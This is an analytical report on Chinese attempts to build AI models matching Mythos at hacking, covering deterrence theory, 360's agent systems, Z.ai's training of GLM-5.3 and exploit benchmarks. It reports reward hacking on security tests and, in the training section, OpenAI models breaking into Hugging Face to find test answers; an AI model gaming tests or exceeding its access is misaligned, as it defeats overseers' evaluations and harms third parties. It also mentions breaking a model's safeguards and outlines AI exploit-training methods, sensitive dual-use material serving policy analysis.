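To retaliate, a country must know who attacked it. A missile can be traced to where it was launched, but hackers can route an attack through servers in several countries or leave false clues. After a theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Nye doesn't think this rules out deterrence. Governments can use spies as well as technical evidence to find the culprit, and an attacker can never be sure that it won't be identified.

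To deter an attack, a country also needs a way to hit back. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a summary of his 2017 book of the same name, Buchanan explains that a targeted and damaging cyberattack usually requires access to the target's network well in advance. The attacker has to study the network and adapt its code to it, and cannot easily use the resulting attack against another target. A Chinese model can speed up the writing of exploits, but China would still need to prepare attacks on particular American networks and keep its access to them secret until it was needed.

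China could also retaliate by other means. Nye stresses that a country can answer a cyberattack with sanctions or military force, and American policy explicitly keeps these options open. China has nuclear weapons and a large conventional military, so an American cyberattack that crippled the country would be extremely risky even without a Chinese Mythos. Such a model would add most to deterrence in less extreme cases, where Beijing wanted to respond in kind without starting a war.

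### Whether the threat is believable

Most serious intrusions are espionage, according to Nye. A threat to black out American cities in retaliation for stolen documents would not be credible, because carrying it out would risk war over something states routinely do to each other.

*Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2017) goes further and rejects deterrence as the basis of American strategy. Deterrence is meant to prevent contact between opposing forces by threatening force. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that opponents in cyberspace are in constant contact because their networks are connected. Hackers can gain a lasting advantage through many small operations, each too minor to count as an armed attack. *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2017) adds that the United States was losing ground while it relied on restraint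 and threats. Both researchers want it to compete through continuous operations of its own instead.

The relationship between China and the United States supports the view that hacking ability does not deter espionage. Both countries had skilled hackers long before Mythos, and neither deterred the other from spying. A better tool on each side seems unlikely to change that.

Nye offers a partial counterexample. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, and in the summer of 2015 it threatened sanctions. That September, Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would support the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. Nye says this changed China's stated policy and perhaps its behaviour. If so, a threat worked far below the level of war, but it was a narrow economic threat against a clearly defined activity,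 and Washington did not have to show Beijing a new hacking weapon to make it work.

Criminals would be even harder to deter. Zhou himself said that Mythos had "democratised" cyberattacks (Shen, 2026, *Mutually assured disruption?*). If he is right, many future attackers will be small groups that are hard to identify and have no country to retaliate against. Only better defences would protect China from them.

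### A supply of new exploits

Zhou has a good reply to some of these objections, which assume that exploits are scarce and that a rival can make them useless with a patch. A cyber-capable model can keep producing new ones. Nye made a related point about arms control when he wrote that a stockpile of cyber weapons, once gone, "could quickly be re-created". AI has made this faster, as the attacks on FreeBSD and WeChat showed.

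With such a model, China could reveal a few exploits to prove its ability and still have others. It could also replace any that American patches made useless. Slow patching strengthens this argument, since most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November still had no known patch.

A Chinese model might deter an attack even if it were weaker than the American one. Jervis (1978) similarly argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike and destroy the attacker's cities does not need to match every missile the other side builds.

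But unlike the two sides' submarine missiles, two models that search the same software can undo each other's work. If the American model finds the same flaws first and the software's makers repair them, the weaker Chinese model's exploits no longer work. Zhou's reply is therefore strongest if the two models find different flaws or if repairs are slow. Even then, China would still have to identify an attacker, get into its networks beforehand and make a threat against espionage believable.

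### Why both countries may build anyway

Even if a Chinese model would be a poor deterrent, fear can lead China to build one. Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Neither side needs to want a conflict. The table applies the dilemma to each country's choice between building a cyber-capable model and holding back. Each box gives China's ranking of the outcome, then the American ranking, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

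| | United States holds back | United States builds |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 1, 1: neither has the capability | 4, 2: only the United States has it |
| **China builds** | 2, 4: only China has it | 3, 3: both have it, after a costly race |

With these rankings, which Jervis takes from a game called the Stag Hunt, both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But China should hold back only if it is confident that the United States will too. Suppose the outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to China, from best to worst, and p is the probability that the United States holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so China does better by holding back only if p is more than one half. If being the only country without the capability is a disaster worth −6 points instead of 0, holding back is worth 9p − 6, and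 p must be more than seven-eighths. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Jervis's claim that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else.

Zhou, by contrast, said that the June controls on Fable 5 proved that Washington wanted "an absolute monopoly" on the capability. A country that prefers a monopoly to mutual restraint will build whether or not the other does, at least if the choice arises only once. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides build although both would be better off if neither did. Zhou's evidence is weak, because Washington soon let the public use Fable 5 again, and Zhou himself thought that people could get Mythos-level abilities out of it by breaking its safeguards.

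The United States already has the capability, so China is choosing between the two outcomes in the right-hand column, and building is the better one under either set of preferences. Holding back would also have a larger downside than the table shows, because hacking skill comes with general ability, and a country that wanted to avoid it might have to limit its best general models.

### Telling defence from attack

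The rankings in the table assume that one country's model threatens the other. If China could build a purely defensive model, the United States would have little to fear from it, and both countries could make themselves safer by building such models. Jervis writes that a clear difference between offensive and defensive weapons "comes close to abolishing" the security dilemma. States could then see whether a rival was preparing to attack, and they could agree to ban only the offensive weapons.

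Cyber-capable models make this difficult because the same search can lead to a patch or an exploit. Zhou called for a Chinese system for both attack and defence, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). Anthropic presents Project Glasswing as a defensive effort, but Guo and Li cite a Financial Times report from June that the company was also helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. Chen Yixin named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure because of what they could do, without alleging that anyone had used them against China.

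It is easier to judge what a country does with the flaws it finds. If it reports a flaw in shared software to the maker, the repair protects its rival too. A flaw it keeps secret can help it attack, and Jervis considers weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive. But rivals can see only the flaws a country reports, and cannot check how many it has kept secret. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in the journal International Security, a state also often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it is peaceful. Here it would have to give up flaws it might want to use in a war.

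The danger also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Jervis calls it "doubly dangerous" when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Buchanan said in 2017 that almost everyone believed attackers had the advantage in cyberspace, and he worried that this belief would tempt states to strike first. AI could increase the danger while models find flaws faster than people can repair them, but it could help defenders if repairs catch up. In Buchanan's optimistic scenario, defences become good enough for states to protect themselves without breaking into each other's networks.

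For now, states also break into each other's networks for defensive reasons. The NSA once hacked the computers of Chinese hackers to learn what they were planning, and Buchanan asks how China would have interpreted this if it had noticed. A Chinese deterrent would create the same problem for the United States. To retaliate quickly, China would have to enter American networks in peacetime, and an American official who discovered the intrusion could not easily tell it from preparation for a first strike.

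Such mistakes have happened. In the 1990s, when tensions with Iraq were high, American officials feared that Iraq was behind a series of break-ins at US computer systems, but the culprits were three teenagers. KSAT's *UK cyberspying chief says the West is between peace and war* (2026) reports that Anne Keast-Butler, head of Britain's electronic intelligence agency, GCHQ, said in May 2026 that the risk of miscalculation was as high as she had seen in three decades of national security work. She was speaking mainly about Russia, but the same uncertainty affects relations with China.

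### The claims as signals

James Griffiths, a former GCHQ officer who now runs a cybersecurity consultancy, thinks the Chinese announcements are themselves meant to deter. In June both 360 and Z.ai said they had matched or could rival Mythos. Griffiths told The Independent, as Kıbrıs Manşet (2026) reports in Turkish, that it was no surprise for China to say so publicly, and he called the link to nuclear deterrence a power play. He summed up the message as a warning that China would use such tools against anyone who used them against it. *Kako će izgledati i kada će doći do AI 'kibernetičkog nuklearnog rata'*, a Croatian article from tportal that also draws on The Independent, reports that he said nobody could yet confirm the claims were fully true.

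A claim of this kind can deter an attack even if it is false, as long as the other side cannot rule it out. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thought a Chinese system was bound to appear, even if it wasn't as good as Mythos. American planners therefore have reason to take the claims seriously before anyone has tested them.

Still, the theory fits Zhou only loosely. He runs a company and has no authority to order retaliation. In the same speech, he admitted that Chinese models were well behind the best Western ones, which someone trying to frighten Washington would probably have left out. The speech makes more sense as a pitch to Chinese customers and officials that the country had to start now with 360's tools.

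## How Chinese firms build their equivalents

Chinese companies are trying to match the hacking ability of Mythos in three ways. 360 builds agent systems around models that are weaker than the best American ones. Z.ai trains one of its existing models further on practical tasks. Moonshot AI has built a very large model, Kimi K3. Chinese work on automated hacking predates all three efforts and began by copying an American contest.

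### The Robot Hacking Games

On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems attacked one another in Las Vegas without human help, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency. The contest had begun with more than 100 teams, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each system had to find flaws, patch its own software without slowing it down, and submit working attacks on the others. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against 14 human teams. Cary (2021), in *Robot Hacking Games*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that Mayhem led some of them in the first ten hours but finished behind all 14.

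Such systems relied on older techniques than today's models do. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values lead to which part of the program. Schneier notes in *AIs as Computer Hackers* that none of the 2016 teams used modern machine learning.

DARPA never repeated the Grand Challenge, although it ran a related contest for AI systems from 2023 to 2025. China turned the format into a series. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank, compared Mayhem's brief lead over human hackers to the program AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion earlier in 2016. In an influential article the next year, he urged China to develop its own "offensive and defensive robots". The first Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan in late 2017, with server racks decorated like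 those in Las Vegas. Only three of the 22 teams came from abroad, and a Chinese military university won. A source told Cary that one Chinese team had copied code published by a participant in the American contest and hoped it would work.

China held at least seven of these contests between 2017 and 2021. The prizes were small, about $50,000 compared with $250,000 in private competitions. Cary thinks organisations took part anyway because the Communist Party had made the technology a priority, and those able to work on it could not risk staying away. The Ministry of State Security helped supervise the early contests, and the military gradually took over. By 2021 a laboratory under the army's weapons development department was running one.

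The contests trained people and brought teams together, but they did not produce a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Cary found in 2021 that nobody had combined finding, exploiting and patching flaws in one complete tool. By then, more than four years before Mythos, 360's chief executive was already calling automated flaw-finding an "Assassin's Mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that gives a weaker side an advantage over a stronger enemy.

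### 360's team of agents

360 bases its current approach on the premise that Chinese models trail American ones by 20 to 30 per cent in basic ability, as Zhou Hongyi has admitted. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that if the American method is to raise a genius hacker, 360's is to "organise a professional attack-and-defence team". In June he presented two products: Tulongfeng, which looks for flaws, and Yitianzhen, which defends networks.

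Tulongfeng divides a search among many agents. According to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the launch, the agents first consider how an attacker might approach the target and select the most exposed parts, then follow data from those parts through the program, from one file to the next. Tracing data across files can reveal a flaw that may be invisible in any single file. For example, one file might read the length of a message from the network, while another copies that many bytes into a space that is too small.

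When the agents find a possible flaw, they set up an isolated copy of the software, write an attack and run it, so 360 counts only flaws it has confirmed. After each search, the agents review how it went and save the lessons for the next one. Anthropic's method for Mythos Preview also ranks the files, searches them in parallel and checks the results, but it relies more on the model's own reasoning and less on procedures and knowledge supplied from outside than 360's does.

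Much of that knowledge comes from two decades of selling antivirus software and other security products. According to *让Agent挖漏洞* ("Getting agents to dig for flaws") (李, 2026), 360 has reported 250,000 vulnerabilities to regulators and holds 38 billion samples of attacks. It has used some of this material to train a specialised security model and put the rest into its agents, partly as ready-made instructions for particular jobs. Zhou said that a model worth 80 points by itself can perform at 90 with such a system around it, though these numbers are illustrative and do not come from a test.

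Because 360 concentrates on the most exposed parts of a program, it finds fewer flaws than it would by searching everything, and it can miss flaws in places its agents ranked as safe. Zhou based his claim that Tulongfeng equals Mythos on the system's ability to find the three most common types of flaw. That is a modest standard, and it shows little about how hard those flaws were to find or exploit.

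Yitianzhen, by contrast, is designed to handle security alerts. Companies' security software produces a constant stream of them, mostly false alarms, and analysts have to decide which to act on. Yitianzhen is meant to judge the alerts, plan a response based on the actual network and carry it out almost without human help. Zhou compared the change to self-driving. He argued that this kind of defence would still be needed even if China had its own Mythos, because flaws will never run out. Two weeks after the launch, 360 was still preparing to put Yitianzhen into service, so it was less ready than the launch had suggested.

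### How much an agent system can add

An experiment with a very small model gives some support to Zhou's approach. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) hid nine weaknesses in a test program and searched for them with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They combined it with software that looked for suspicious patterns in the code, a collection of attacks written by hand, and a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs. The complete system found all nine weaknesses. Without the handmade parts, the model could not confirm any of them with a crash, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

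So a good agent system can make a weak model look very capable. But nearly all the ability in this experiment came from parts written by people who knew what kinds of weakness to expect. An unusual flaw in a mature program such as Linux is a harder target. 360's databases should help most with flaws that resemble old ones.

Riegler and colleagues also describe AgentFlow, a program that automatically redesigns agent systems to improve them. Using an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox. This is stronger evidence for 360's approach because nobody had planted these flaws, though finding them took 192 specialised chips a week.

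Still, a better model improves the same agent system. Cloudflare, an American company that runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tested Mythos Preview in systems it had tuned to over-report flaws. Mythos Preview was better at combining several flaws into a working demonstration, and its reports took less time to check. An agent system can prompt a weaker model to try such combinations, but it cannot guarantee that the model will find the right one.

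Tencent has also made the agent approach work, although Zhou claimed that only 360 had. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), published two days after Mythos Preview, describes a shift from manual to industrial flaw-finding. Automated scans now cover software that was once too obscure or too scattered to be worth an expert's time.

### Doubts about 360's earlier claims

360 had made similar claims before the June launch. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at the university ETH Zurich, examined them in April for Natto Thoughts, a research group on Chinese cybersecurity. By then 360 was saying that a system of cooperating agents had found close to 1,000 flaws. It also credited the system with about half of the flaws the company found at the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest that 360 won.

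SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* summarises his findings. 360's most striking claim was that an agent took only minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. 360 also claimed to have found a flaw in the core of Windows, but Microsoft credits that discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. 360 may have found it independently, but the conflicting credit makes its own list of discoveries a poor measure of what its system can do. In June Zhou again mentioned a Windows flaw and said Microsoft had recognised it. CBINEWS gives no identifying number for that flaw, so it could be the disputed one.

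Benincasa concluded that 360's system did not yet appear to match the reasoning described for Mythos. He thought it was closer to Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that speeds up separate stages of a researcher's work but doesn't do the whole job. Even if 360 exaggerated some of its claims, he told Bloomberg in an article carried by Insurance Journal (2026), AI was becoming "something closer to a scalable engine for vulnerability research", and companies like 360 were well placed to develop it in China.

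### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Z.ai improved the model itself. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code, which produces a base model. In post-training, it then learns to use this knowledge, for example to follow instructions or complete a programming job. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training.

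The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward that depends on the result. Security suits this method because a computer can check many of the results. For example, a task might give the model a program with a known flaw and ask for an input that triggers it. The checker runs the program on that input with a tool that detects memory errors, and awards 1 point for the right kind of crash and 0 for anything else. CyberGym, a widely used test, has 1,507 tasks of this form, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Developers can build similar tasks for training.

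In a simple version of the method, the developer compares each reward with the model's average on that task. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, its average is 0.1, so a success counts as 1 − 0.1 = +0.9 and a failure as 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Training makes the steps of the successful attempt much more likely and those of the failed ones slightly less likely. If the model always fails or always succeeds, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so useful tasks have to be difficult but possible.

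Complete exploits are hard to learn this way because they require many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will finish the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. A developer can make learning easier by also rewarding intermediate steps, such as gaining the ability to read protected memory. ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, grades models on 16 such partial results.

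Z.ai needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it used AI agents to build them. The agents modelled the environments on real software projects and wrote exercises for each, some of which took days to complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). In one exercise, the model had to find out why another AI model was training slowly, speed up the training and prove that the results had not got worse. Most of the exercises Z.ai has described are ordinary software engineering of this kind.

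A separate agent first checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai tested these graders and counted a grader's verdict only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected work that was unfinished or not started. Without this check, during training, a faulty grader could have rewarded the model for doing nothing.

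Long tasks also slow training. If the developer waits for a whole batch of attempts to finish, chips can sit idle until the longest one ends. Z.ai instead trains on attempts one at a time. It also cuts the records of long attempts into shorter segments so that the model can learn from them.

Developers also have to prevent reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without properly doing the task. ExploitBench shows how easily this can happen with security tasks. Depending on the model, only 36 to 83 per cent of the results it recorded involved the flaw that the task was about, and the rest involved a different one. Either would serve a real attacker, but a checker that looks only at the outcome may also reward a model for breaking the test itself. OpenAI's models did something similar in July, when they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

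### Whether the hacking skill was "emergent"

Z.ai called its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". AI researchers usually call an ability emergent if it appears during general training without the developer aiming for it. Z.ai similarly wrote in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training.

But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws better by having it practise on security tasks in controlled environments. The DeepLearning.AI article offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and it got better at this as intended, but Z.ai had not planned for it to become more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at exploiting them.

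On this account, the model's ability to find flaws was not "emergent", and its ability to exploit them was only partly so. The same article attributes the rise in exploitation to the model "pursuing available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities", so at least some of the training seems to have rewarded attacks directly. Z.ai may still have been surprised by the size of the gain, because a modest general improvement can produce a large jump in exploits. In the earlier example of an attack with ten steps, a model that improves from 50 to 60 per cent on each step completes the whole attack about six times as often.

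Developers can remove a model's cyber skill by leaving security exercises out of its training only if the skill comes from those exercises. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill came with good programming, in which case leaving them out would not remove it. Training GLM-5.2's base model twice, with and without the security tasks, and comparing the results could show where the skill comes from. Outsiders can't do this with Z.ai's recipe, because the company has not disclosed the training data it used for GLM-5.3.

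### Kimi K3 and the use of scale

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3's 753 billion. A larger model can store more knowledge and recognise more complicated patterns if its developer has enough data and computing power to train it. Since Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from its general ability, building the largest possible general model is a plausible way to get the same skill.

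A model of this size would be extremely expensive to run if every parameter took part in producing every piece of text. Developers avoid this with a design called mixture of experts. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, whose designs are identical, are a well-documented example. They process text in 78 successive layers, and 75 of these contain 256 small networks, or experts, that work side by side. For each token, a component called the router gives every expert a score and activates only the best eight. One additional expert always runs. The layer adds up their results, with more weight for experts that scored higher:

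output = E₀(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here x is the layer's input, E₀ is the expert that always runs, E₁ to E₈ are the eight selected experts, and g₁ to g₈ are their weights. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns each one a subject such as hacking or history. The experts specialise during training, often in ways that have no obvious meaning to people.

With this design, GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, or 5 per cent. A model performs roughly two calculations per active parameter, so GLM-5.3 performs about 80 billion calculations per token, instead of the 1.5 trillion it would perform if it used every parameter.

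The design saves calculations but not storage, because the router may send the next token to any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes and GLM-5.3 takes up 753. Holding the parameters alone requires at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each for Kimi K3, and at least 10 for GLM-5.3. A program called colibri runs GLM-5.2 on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory by loading experts from disk as needed, but this is much slower.

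Kimi K3 is larger than GLM-5.3 and ties with it on a general index of AI ability, but it scored well below GLM-5.3 on exploits in tests by Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3 and had an interest in the result. The gap still suggests that the right training can make up for a model's smaller size. Moonshot could give Kimi K3 similar training, and the larger model might gain even more from it.

### Costs, chips and copying

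| | Agent system | Post-training | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main cost** | Expert labour, then computing for every search | Practice environments and long attempts at tasks | Training from scratch on huge amounts of text |
| **Need for chips** | Small at first, but grows with each search | Substantial | Greatest, both to train and to run |
| **What rivals can copy** | The general method, but not private data | Published methods, and the model if its weights are public | The finished model if its weights are public, but hardly the training |

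An agent system is the cheapest to start with, but its owner pays again for every search. AgentFlow ran for a week on 192 chips, which is about 32,000 chip-hours, or some $65,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. 王 reports in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* ("As AI reprices vulnerabilities, 360 wants to build a Chinese Mythos") that Zhou warned that agents left free to explore can get stuck in a loop and use up 100 million tokens without a reliable result. Zhou was talking about AI agents in business generally, and recommended giving them fixed procedures and limited tools.

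Low Chinese prices make such waste easier to afford. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million tokens that GLM-5.3 produces, while Glasswing members were to pay $125 for Mythos Preview. The same money therefore buys about 28 times as many attempts with GLM-5.3, which helps only if the extra attempts succeed often enough. When Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 six hours per task instead of two on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing, the model solved only about a quarter more tasks, 130 instead of 105 out of 869.

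Post-training let Z.ai avoid the expense of a new base model. GLM-5.3 appeared on 14 August, about two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai has not published the cost, but long exercises take a lot of computing power, as do the agents that build and grade them. Competitors can use much of the method because Z.ai built its training software on two open-source technologies. They would still have to create their own exercises, which may be the most valuable part.

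Scaling up suits China least because it depends most on advanced chips. At a conference in Beijing in January, Yao Shunyu, an AI researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, named chip production as a main bottleneck, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. He said Chinese researchers can usually copy a way of training base models within months once someone has proved that it works, but he was less sure that China had enough people willing to try unproven methods. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks.

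Companies can also combine the three approaches. Cloudflare's engineers recommend treating models as "interchangeable components" of an agent system. They also recommend using one model to find flaws and another to check them, because a single model tends to analyse code the same way each time. 360 could put GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 into Tulongfeng and benefit from training it did not pay for. The gap of 20 to 30 per cent that Zhou described in June therefore does not permanently limit what 360 can build.

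### 360's alliance

Along with its tools, 360 announced an alliance called Rock Shield (磐石之盾), which Zhou presented as China's answer to Project Glasswing. Alliance members and operators of critical infrastructure get early access to Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen. IT168's *周鸿祎ISC宣布打造中国版Mythos，360联手信创巨头发起“磐石之盾”安全协作计划* (2026) lists the first members, including the operating system makers Kylin and UnionTech; the chip designers Hygon, Phytium and Biren; the database company Dameng; and the business software company Kingdee. According to Wang's article on 360's plans, 20 Chinese suppliers joined 360 in launching the alliance.

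Most of these companies belong to a national effort to replace foreign hardware and software with Chinese products. Including them makes sense for defence, because they can fix the flaws 360 finds in their own products. The alliance also gives 360 a group of likely customers and access to products that few foreign researchers examine. An important difference from Glasswing is that 360's partners joined largely on the basis of the company's own claims, whereas outsiders had begun to test the model Anthropic gave its partners.

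### Tang Jie's prediction

The Decoder reports that Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Z.ai, estimated in June that a Chinese model of the Mythos class would arrive by the end of 2026. Tang has an obvious interest in such a forecast, but Anthropic's chief executive made a similar one in April, suggesting that Chinese developers or open-source models could match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz agreed with him.

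Whether GLM-5.3 already fulfilled the prediction in August depends on what "Mythos class" means. In Z.ai's tests, it was slightly better than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws but far worse at turning flaws into attacks. Tang described it on X as "built to code" and "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Mythos Preview caused alarm in April mainly because it could write complete attacks by itself, and GLM-5.3 did not yet match it in that ability.

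## Whether Chinese models match the American ones

By autumn 2026 the strongest Chinese model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched leading American models at triggering known flaws and was close to April's Mythos Preview at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 was well behind newer American models at carrying an attack through a whole network. It can also help researchers find new flaws in mature software, but nobody has published a fair comparison with American models at this task.

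Announcements of parity usually rest on only one of these four abilities, though a model can have one and lack another. A model that can crash a program may be unable to take control of it, and one that can take control of a program may be unable to find its way through a network of twenty machines.

### Triggering known flaws

Z.ai's main evidence of parity is a score on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must trigger known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Each task supplies a short description of the vulnerability and the program's unpatched code. The description tells the model what to look for, so CyberGym does not measure the ability to find vulnerabilities, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out.

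In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 passed 84.5 per cent of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5 passed 83.8 per cent, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The difference is about 11 tasks, and each score has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so the models are level. Scores this high also leave little room to tell strong models apart. GLM-5.2 had already scored 77.2 per cent, and the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* calls the previous generation of cyber tests saturated.

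A November test by the Israeli company A Security gave a similar result with flaws that no model could have seen before. The company built web applications, each with 14 planted flaws and realistic defences such as firewalls. Each model used A Security's agent system and followed up the same 100 leads. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run, matching Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of five commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

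Of 14 flaws, 93 per cent is 13 and 86 per cent is 12, so first and second place were one flaw apart. DeepSeek had a clearer advantage on price, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. But A Security did not test any Anthropic models, and flaws in small web applications are easier targets than those in a browser or an operating system.

### Turning flaws into exploits

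Chinese models have had more trouble turning a flaw into a working attack. The most detailed evidence comes from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's engine for web code. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable version of V8, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it can, and in each turn it can think and use one tool.

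There are 16 milestones. At the lowest, the model's code only runs the faulty lines, and at the next it crashes V8. The model must then control memory inside V8's sandbox, which separates web code from the rest of the computer, and later memory outside it. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution. Grading software checks each milestone directly. For example, to test whether an attack can read protected memory, the software writes a random number there and has the attack code return it, then repeats the test with new numbers so that a fixed answer fails.

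Lee and Brumley found in May that eight publicly available models could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 achieved code execution, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own programming tool. Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws.

Later testers have reported either the share of milestones a model reached or the number of complete exploits. The table draws on CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026); the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026); Z.ai's August announcement; and Anthropic's September test, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart.

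| Tester and month | Measure | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, July | Milestones reached | GLM-5.2: 21% | Mythos Preview: 57%; GPT-5.5: 41%; Opus 4.8: 38% |
| US and British governments, July | Code execution | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Z.ai, August | ExploitBench score | GLM-5.3: 54% | Mythos 5: 78% |
| Anthropic, September | Attempts ending in a complete exploit | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |

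Kimi K3 reached 32 per cent of the milestones, more than half of Mythos Preview's share, but never achieved code execution. Its standing therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

Kimi K3's result of 0 out of 41 rules out a success rate anywhere near the 49 per cent of the best American models, but it doesn't rule out a rate of a few per cent. If the model's real success rate were 7 per cent on every task, the chance of 41 failures in a row would be 0.93 to the power of 41, or about 5 per cent. An attacker who made hundreds of attempts might therefore still get a complete exploit.

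GLM-5.3 appeared four weeks after Kimi K3 and did much better. Z.ai found it far behind Mythos 5, but it comes close to the older Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 completed 12 per cent of its attempts and Mythos Preview 14 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic also gave the models 100 tasks that required taking control of a program. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos on 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first in A Security's test of breaking into web applications, so skill at that is a poor guide to skill at taking control of a program.

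Comparing models within one test is safer than comparing numbers from different testers. Mythos Preview, for example, achieved code execution on 44 per cent of the flaws in Lee and Brumley's test but in only 14 per cent of its attempts in Anthropic's. Part of the gap may come from counting flaws rather than attempts, since a model that exploits a flaw in three attempts out of ten can count as having solved it.

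On a broader test, GLM-5.3 was further behind. *ExploitGym* has 898 tasks, each based on a known flaw in an ordinary program, V8 or the Linux kernel. Each task contains a secret text that a model can reach only by running unauthorised code. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 solved 181 and 247. In September CAISI measured a success rate of 9.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, according to ilSoftware.it's *Anthropic*, which is lower than Z.ai's two-hour result of about 12 per cent.

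### Carrying out a whole attack

To take over a company's network, an intruder has to explore it, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and recover when something fails. UK AISI tests models on these skills with "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network, of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

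UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a multi-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times out of ten.

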